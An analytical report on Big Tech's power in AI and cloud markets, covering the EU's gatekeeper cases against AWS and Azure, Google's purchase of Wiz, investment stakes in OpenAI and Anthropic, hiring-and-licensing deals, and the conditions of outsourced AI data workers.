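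Interoperability standards would address that difficulty more directly, by making it easier for software in one cloud to run in another or use services there. The Parliament could then more easily have kept its archive tool on Amazon's servers while using a model hosted elsewhere. Easy switching would help customers that wanted to leave Amazon or another provider entirely. But neither measure guarantees that customers would choose a smaller provider, and SOMO's count would stay the same if one moved from Amazon to Microsoft.

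### The EU's cases against Amazon and Microsoft

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers under the DMA. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. AWS and Azure do not meet those thresholds, partly because people who use an app rarely have a direct relationship with the cloud company behind it. The Commission can still designate a service after a market investigation, though according to ICLE it had done so only once before, for Apple's iPadOS.

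On 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should both be designated as gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their investment, their large and settled customer bases, and the cost of switching. It also describes their AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and finds that the two companies appear to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. This is close to SOMO's argument that models bring customers to the cloud, but the announcement gives no supporting figures.

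The Commission's final decision seems to be late. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission had a draft decision, though the date could slip. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) said that two unnamed sources had told Reuters the designations were coming, but the Commission had not confirmed them. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply, so a December decision would take effect in practice around June 2027.

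Google Cloud is missing from the cases. It had about 14% of the world market in early 2026, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Microsoft. ICLE notes that the DMA has no market-share cutoff and that the Commission has not explained the omission, though market share could justify starting with the two largest providers. A Microsoft spokesperson told Reuters that ignoring the growth of Google Cloud and its Gemini models would "tilt the market in a harmful way". Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, but the omission is hard to reconcile with SOMO's concern about vertical integration, since Google, like Microsoft, operates at every level of the supply chain. The EU has also allowed Google to buy the cloud security company Wiz.

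Designation would deliver only part of what SOMO asked for.

| SOMO's demand | What gatekeeper status would bring |
|---|---|
| Utility-style regulation | A ban on favouring the company's own products, without general price control |
| Structural separation | No break-up |
| Interoperability standards | A duty to work with rival services |
| Easy switching | A duty to let customers move their data |

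A company that broke these rules could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. It is uncertain how well the rules fit cloud services, and the Commission is studying this in a third investigation, which covers technical barriers, access to data, product bundling and unbalanced contracts. ICLE expects a report around May 2027. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore have to comply within weeks of the Commission's findings on whether the rules need changing.

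The Commission's announcement also doesn't explain how the duties would apply to model marketplaces. A ban on self-preferencing might prevent Amazon from promoting its own models over Anthropic's, but it would do little about SOMO's more basic complaint that developers need Amazon, Microsoft or Google to reach customers.

### Size and gatekeeping

ICLE argues that the Commission has confused being large with being a gatekeeper. A shop that runs its website on AWS depends on AWS much as it depends on electricity, but its customers don't reach the shop "through" AWS as they would through a marketplace. The Commission has declined to designate X, Gmail and Outlook.com, despite their size, because they were not important gateways. ICLE accepts that the DMA expressly covers cloud computing, but argues that the Commission must still prove that AWS and Azure each control access between two groups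 of users. ICLE acknowledges that Amazon has made nearly identical arguments.

This objection is a good one when a customer only rents storage or computing power. It is weaker for model marketplaces, which connect developers with customers looking for models. Anthropic, for example, reached the Parliament through Bedrock. ICLE quotes a ruling by the EU's General Court that a gateway need not be the only channel to users, as long as it is an important one. A marketplace could therefore still be a gateway even if developers can sell through their own websites. But the Commission proposes to designate AWS and Azure as cloud services, and a case built mainly on their marketplaces would leave out much of their business.

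ICLE also doubts that either company's position is entrenched. AWS's share of the world market fell from about 32% in 2021 to 28% in early 2026, while specialised AI clouds reached about 5%. In a 2026 survey of 753 people who make decisions about cloud services, the software company Flexera found that 83% ran workloads on AWS and 79% on Azure, so most must have used both.

The fall in AWS's share is evidence that competitors can challenge AWS. It is weaker evidence that they can challenge SOMO's three companies as a group, because Microsoft and Google gained share and the three still held 63% between them. The survey is also limited evidence, since companies often put different jobs on different clouds and can't easily move a job once it is running, as Ofcom and the CMA caution. ICLE replies that providers must still compete for new work, especially in AI, which restrains the terms they can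 offer everyone. That is plausible for a company starting a new AI product, but less convincing when the product needs years of records already stored in one cloud.

ICLE cites steep declines in quality-adjusted prices, but these ran from 2009 to 2016, and it concedes that list prices for some services have changed little since the mid-2010s.

### Whether marketplaces widen choice

A marketplace can also give customers more choice. Bedrock let the Parliament compare Amazon's model with a competitor's and choose the competitor's. Developers increasingly sell through several clouds. *Claude Cowork now runs on Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry*, from the personal newsletter unfilteredbits, describes an Anthropic product available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. OpenAI's revised contract with Microsoft allows it to sell through any cloud. ICLE says that services such as Bedrock give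 start-ups access to advanced models and computing resources.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, reply that the leading closed models, which customers can't download, largely bypass European cloud providers. Even a "sovereign" version of OpenAI's service that the software company SAP offers for Germany runs on Azure. On this view, customers can choose from more models but still have little choice of who hosts them. Competition among three hosts still helps, particularly when a developer is negotiating with them, but it doesn't remove the dependence that SOMO counted.

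A company with its own computing power may still turn to a large cloud platform, as the translation company DeepL did. DeepL had trained its models at a data centre in Sweden and advertised that it processed customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it was entering a partnership with AWS and would no longer process their data exclusively on its own servers. Kaltheuner and Saari infer that DeepL needed fast service worldwide for live voice translation, and that large companies could buy its product more easily through Amazon's software marketplace. They deny that AWS simply offers a better product, but they concede much of that argument by writing that no European provider could have met DeepL's needs.

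Open-weight (downloadable) models are another way to avoid the three companies. The developer publishes the model itself, so a university, a company or a European cloud provider can run a copy. Mistral, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba have all released such models. Once a model is released, its developer can't control where customers use it, but running it still requires paying for chips.

The largest open-weight models need expensive chips reserved for them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own large numbers of chips and can use any spare capacity themselves, while a smaller provider has to buy chips before it knows whether enough customers will come. Kaltheuner and Saari found in June 2026 that European clouds mostly offered smaller, older or compressed models. The largest model at the German provider IONOS had last led its field in mid-2024. The French provider Scaleway was the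 furthest ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025. Customers can therefore already avoid the three large clouds if a smaller model is enough, for example to sort documents or summarise meetings, but those who want the newest and largest open-weight model will often need to rent from the large clouds or find the chips themselves.

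## Acquisitions, investment stakes and outsourced data work

A large technology company can also gain influence over a smaller one by buying it, investing in it or hiring its staff. SOMO tracks these acquisitions in a database it first published in 2025. In March 2026 it added a study of the contractors that supply data work (the labelling, cleaning and checking behind AI models).

### How SOMO counts acquisitions

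SOMO's *Big Tech M&A Tracker* lists deals that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft announced or completed from 2019 to 2025. It leaves out Nvidia, which is central to SOMO's argument about chips. However, SOMO's *Digital Merger Watch*, a network of 17 organisations, sent the European Commission a submission in December 2024 on Nvidia's deal with the software company Run:ai.

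SOMO combined four sources, removed duplicates and checked each deal online. One is the list of acquisitions that gatekeepers must report under the DMA. It starts only in May 2023 but covers more kinds of deal than the others, including deals where a company hires a start-up's staff or licenses its technology. SOMO's basic test for an acquisition is that the buyer acquired at least 51% of the shares. It excludes joint ventures, and investments or partnerships that don't give the large firm control.

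SOMO calls its total a minimum, and it probably misses many small purchases. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in 2019 that Apple bought a company every two to three weeks on average, which would be 17 to 26 a year. The tracker lists ten Apple acquisitions for that year.

SOMO's *Big Tech acquires a new company every 11 days* counts at least 191 purchases from 2019 to 2024. The companies notified the European Commission of seven of these, about 4%. SOMO sometimes gives the number as eight because Amazon also notified the Commission of its planned purchase of iRobot, which it dropped after the Commission objected.

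The 4% figure makes EU oversight look weaker than it was, because only 27 of the 191 companies were based in the EU. SOMO's list includes a British film studio and several Indian online retailers, which the Commission had little reason to examine. Other authorities also review mergers, and the UK's blocked Meta's purchase of Giphy, which is on the list.

In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, SOMO's review of 2025, Çavuş counts at least 25 deals, up from 19 in 2024. Fifteen were in AI-related markets, which include chips, data centres and cloud services. The Commission was notified of only one, Google's purchase of the security company Wiz.

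Most of the increase in 2025, which Çavuş describes as a boom, came from deals where the buyer disputes that EU merger law applies. The tracker marks two of these in 2024 and seven in 2025, while ordinary acquisitions rose only from 17 to 18. The figures fit better with Çavuş's argument that large firms are turning to deals that don't look like acquisitions, though the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

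### Closed websites

SOMO also found that about 67% of the 191 companies' websites were no longer available. This includes sites that had shut down, announced their closure or redirected visitors to the buyer. For example, SOMO would count a start-up's site as unavailable whether Google closed the product or added it to its own cloud service and redirected the old address, although customers may still be able to use the product in the second case.

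SOMO says the figure does not mean that the buyers killed 67% of the companies, but argues that the companies could no longer offer their products independently. That is true of almost any company bought by a larger one, whatever happens to its website. SOMO also gives no comparable figure for start-ups that had other buyers or stayed independent, many of which also close. Digital Merger Watch's *DMW's Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation* (2025) overstates the evidence by saying that nearly two thirds of the companies shut down their websites, since some only redirected visitors.

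SOMO gives examples of possible "killer acquisitions", in which a large firm buys a potential rival and ends its product. Amazon bought bluDiagnostics, which was developing a home fertility tracker, in 2020 and reportedly ended the project in November 2024. Google bought the cloud migration company StratoZone in 2020 and stopped selling its product in 2024. Customers never got the fertility tracker and lost StratoZone's product, but a buyer that wanted only to remove a rival would probably not have waited four years.

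For 2025, Çavuş also checked the companies' services and found that five of the 25 companies had ended theirs partly or entirely. This share, 20%, is smaller than the 67%, but it is better evidence of harm to customers. It could rise, since some of the companies had been acquired only weeks before.

### Why turnover thresholds miss start-ups

Companies have to notify the European Commission of a merger only if their turnover (annual sales) is high enough. This spares the Commission from examining thousands of small deals, but turnover is a poor measure of a young technology company's importance. A start-up may spend years developing a product before it sells much, and a large firm may pay billions for what it expects the product to become. Facebook did not notify the Commission of its 2012 purchase of Instagram because Instagram had no revenue.

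In March 2025, Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition ever. SOMO expected this deal to escape EU review as well. By SOMO's account of the rules, the company being bought needs a turnover of at least €25 million in each of three member states. The Wiz subsidiary responsible for sales in both the UK and the EU had reported only £29 million in the year to January 2024.

### Google's purchase of Wiz

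The European Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* confirms that the deal fell below the thresholds, as SOMO said, but SOMO was wrong about the outcome. The Commission could review the deal only because Google asked it to. Companies can make this request when at least three member states could review a deal under their own laws, as Cyprus, Ireland and Sweden could here. Google probably preferred one review to three. No member state objected, the Commission accepted the case in July 2025, and Google formally notified the deal on 6 January 2026.

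Wiz's software lets a customer check for security weaknesses across several clouds, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. SOMO argued in *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security* that Google could use Wiz to favour its own cloud and draw customers into a "walled garden". It urged the Commission to open an in-depth investigation, in a joint submission with Article 19, the Balanced Economy Project, Rebalance Now and the Open Markets Institute.

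On 10 February 2026, the Commission instead approved the deal without conditions after a first-phase review, which normally lasts up to 25 working days. It noted that Google faces two very strong competitors in cloud infrastructure, Amazon and Microsoft. It concluded that customers could switch to several credible rivals if Google bundled Wiz with its own products or stopped Wiz from working with other clouds. It also found that the data Google would obtain about other cloud companies through Wiz was not commercially sensitive, and that other security companies could generally get it too.

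SOMO's *EU sides with Big Tech*, a joint statement by civil society groups, calls this assessment too narrow. The groups argue that the presence of Amazon and Microsoft won't stop Google from making it harder for smaller cloud providers to compete. This is their best point, because the Commission's announcement doesn't discuss those providers specifically. But the Commission had asked customers and rival suppliers about the risks, and the groups offer no evidence that customers would find it hard to replace Wiz. The Commission's conclusion therefore seems better supported, at least for large customers.

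### Investment stakes

A large firm can also influence a start-up without buying it. Çavuş cites Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, for roughly 27% of the company's for-profit arm, and Google's $3 billion investment in Anthropic, for a reported 14%. The tracker omits both investments because neither gave the investor control.

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI dates from OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. Any shares OpenAI has since sold to others would have reduced that percentage. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising a Microsoft filing, reports that Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of the promised $13 billion by the end of 2025. In its annual report to June 2026, Microsoft accounted for the stake using the equity method, which is normally for investments that bring significant influence but not control. OpenAI is also a Microsoft customer. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than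 Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of the total.

More recent figures are available for the stakes in Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Google held 13.4% at the listing and Amazon held 14.6%. Google's percentage had hardly changed since SOMO's report, but its investment had grown from $3 billion to about $33 billion. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and also held notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if fully converted. The terms currently prevent this, because Amazon can convert the notes only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic.

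Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company can use them to choose directors or force a sale. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a contract also capped Google's stake at 15%. Anthropic's seven founders control most decisions. This is a serious objection to treating the stakes as takeovers.

Amazon and Google get more leverage from supplying Anthropic's computing power and selling its models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's prospectus says these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", although they sell competing models. Their stakes may help Anthropic, since an investor has less reason to harm a company it partly owns.

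Smaller investments may matter too. Kim and Widder (2025), in *'Big Cloud' is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, used the commercial database Crunchbase to study start-up investments by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each was the only investor in 53% to 57% of its deals, compared with an average of 34% for Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. A start-up with one investor has fewer other sources of support if it wants to change cloud provider. However, many of these deals came through accelerators, programmes that give very young companies money and cloud credits. Such investments are often small, so counting deals exaggerates the influence they bring.

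### Hiring staff and licensing technology

In a hiring-and-licensing deal, a large firm hires a start-up's most important staff and pays to use its technology, but does not buy the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection and Amazon with Adept. Çavuş's main example is Windsurf, which made a tool that helps programmers write code.

In April 2025, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. The deal collapsed, reportedly because OpenAI's contract would have required it to share Windsurf's technology with Microsoft, and Microsoft refused to make an exception. Google then hired Windsurf's top executives and other key staff and licensed its technology, reportedly for $2.4 billion. The start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company for an estimated $250 million.

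Çavuş asks why Google would pay nearly ten times as much for part of Windsurf as Cognition paid for the company. The two prices aren't comparable, because Windsurf had already lost its leaders and licensed its technology to Google when Cognition bought it. OpenAI's reported offer is a better comparison. Google paid 80% of that price without getting the company, which suggests that most of the value was in the people and the technology. However, the licence was not exclusive, so Cognition could still use the technology and compete with Google.

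These deals can escape merger review because the start-up still exists and its shares don't change hands. The UK competition authority has warned that some partnerships and investments "may have been structured to seek to avoid" merger control. Google reported seven acquisitions under the DMA in 2025, including Windsurf, and argued that the Commission had no power to review six of them.

SOMO does not count such deals consistently. According to its page, the tracker includes them if news reports confirm them, but Çavuş says it includes them only if companies reported them under the DMA. The tracker includes Windsurf and Inflection but not Adept, although Amazon's deal with Adept was similar to Microsoft's with Inflection.

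### SOMO's demands on merger control

SOMO wants competition authorities to have "call-in" powers, which would let them investigate deals that fall below the thresholds. It also wants them to review past mergers and to assess partnerships as part of a large firm's wider strategy instead of one at a time.

A call-in power would solve the problem that SOMO feared with Wiz, because the Commission could have reviewed the deal without a request from Google. France's competition authority is making such a power a priority, and the UK has added a threshold aimed at killer acquisitions, according to guidance published by the legal website Mondaq. The main drawback is that the many founders and investors who hope to sell to a larger company may find it harder to raise money if they can't tell which sales an authority will examine.

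More reviews might not lead to more blocked mergers. The European Commission blocked 15 of the 7,354 mergers notified to it over the past twenty years, according to Digital Merger Watch figures reported in Outsource Accelerator's *EU urged to toughen merger rules to rein in Big Tech*. The network sees the low number as a sign of weak enforcement, but it could also mean that most mergers are harmless, or that companies avoid proposing mergers they expect the Commission to block. The Commission has been revising the guidelines it uses to judge mergers, and its staff produced a draft, *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), in April. But the turnover thresholds are in the regulation itself, so new guidelines alone would not bring more small deals under review.

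SOMO's demand on partnerships is harder to put into practice. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), authorities can already treat some partnerships as mergers even if nobody acquires full ownership. But merger rules generally require a change of control, which a small non-voting stake doesn't cause. To act against hundreds of small investments, an authority would need evidence of their combined effect and probably a different law.

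### Who does the data work

Large technology companies buy data work from suppliers and can have a great deal of control over them through contracts alone.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 outside companies for data work. She identified these suppliers from media reports, trade union statements and company publications, because technology companies rarely name them. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used for their models. Silva linked 18 suppliers to Amazon and 15 each to Google and Microsoft. She acknowledges that her list is probably incomplete, so a company may have more suppliers on it only because it attracted more publicity.

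Some of these suppliers are outsourcing companies such as Sama and TELUS Digital, which employ or contract workers. Others, such as Clickworker, are online platforms where people complete tasks as independent contractors and may be paid only if the client approves the result. Twenty of the 30 companies are headquartered in the United States, but many recruit people around the world.

### Allegations and assessments

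Much of Silva's evidence on working conditions is workers' allegations. In 2024, Kenyan data workers reported very low pay, insecure jobs and exposure to harmful content. Workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division through Scale AI said they earned less than the legal minimum wage. In the United States, media reported that GlobalLogic had fired people working on Google's Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. Because these reports cover several countries and suppliers, the problems are unlikely to be isolated, but the reports don't show how common they are.

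Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, provides more systematic evidence. It scores companies using documents, surveys and interviews with workers and managers. It had assessed four of Silva's 30 suppliers, too few to draw conclusions about the other 26, and all four scored below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise.

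Microsoft's assessment of its AI supply chain also identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks. The assessment doesn't confirm any particular allegation, but it makes it hard for large customers to argue that they could not have known about these risks.

In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (2026), the journalist Tatiana Dias, who had investigated the industry separately, describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the supplier Appen. They had to assess 40 posts an hour for about $3.50 and were often not paid at all. Some used ChatGPT to keep up, so the poor conditions also undermined the human checking that Meta was paying for. Appen and Meta declined to answer Dias's questions.

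### How customers influence conditions

Silva argues that large technology companies affect pay and job security even when they don't employ the workers. A single customer can account for 14% to 48% of a supplier's revenue, and that customer usually has several suppliers to choose from, so it can demand lower prices or take its work elsewhere. TELUS has told investors that losing major contracts is a risk and that large customers may push for lower prices.

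In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which had depended on Google for about 30% of its revenue. Appen cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct jobs. A year earlier, US workers on the Google project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to be more efficient, and Silva offers no proof of another motive, although the order of events might suggest that Google was punishing the workers. The case is much stronger evidence that many people can lose their jobs because of one customer's decision.

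Meta's purchase of 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 had a similar effect. The stake was just too small for SOMO's acquisitions tracker, but SOMO called on authorities to block the deal. Google, reportedly worried that Meta would learn about its plans, quickly announced it would stop using Scale AI. Google had reportedly provided about $150 million, or a fifth, of Scale AI's revenue. A month later, Scale AI announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that it was still independent and that no evidence linked Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. Losing such a large customer is a plausible cause of the job cuts, but Silva has no internal documents to prove it.

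Large technology companies also resell data work. Amazon's cloud customers can hire people through its Mechanical Turk platform or choose an outside supplier that Amazon has screened. In its promotional material, Amazon says the screening covers cybersecurity and confidentiality agreements, but doesn't mention pay or working conditions.

### The companies' replies and SOMO's demands

SOMO contacted the five technology companies as well as Appen and Scale AI. Amazon pointed to its supplier standards, which require safe workplaces and respectful treatment. Appen said it had introduced new rates so that all contributors earn at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI called Fairwork's assessment "overly subjective in key areas" and said its safeguards kept earnings at or above local minimum wages. Outsiders can't easily check Appen's and Scale AI's claims without data on pay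 and the unpaid time workers spend looking for tasks.

Silva wants technology companies to name their data suppliers, offer them more stable contracts, check working conditions and give workers a way to complain. Silva also wants governments to apply labour law to these workers whether they are employees or contractors, and competition authorities to consider workers when they review deals such as Meta's investment in Scale AI. Naming suppliers would cost the companies little and would help researchers and unions trace complaints to the right customer. It would not by itself raise workers' pay, which would depend more on the prices customers pay and on whether governments enforce minimum wages for people who work from home for a company in another country.
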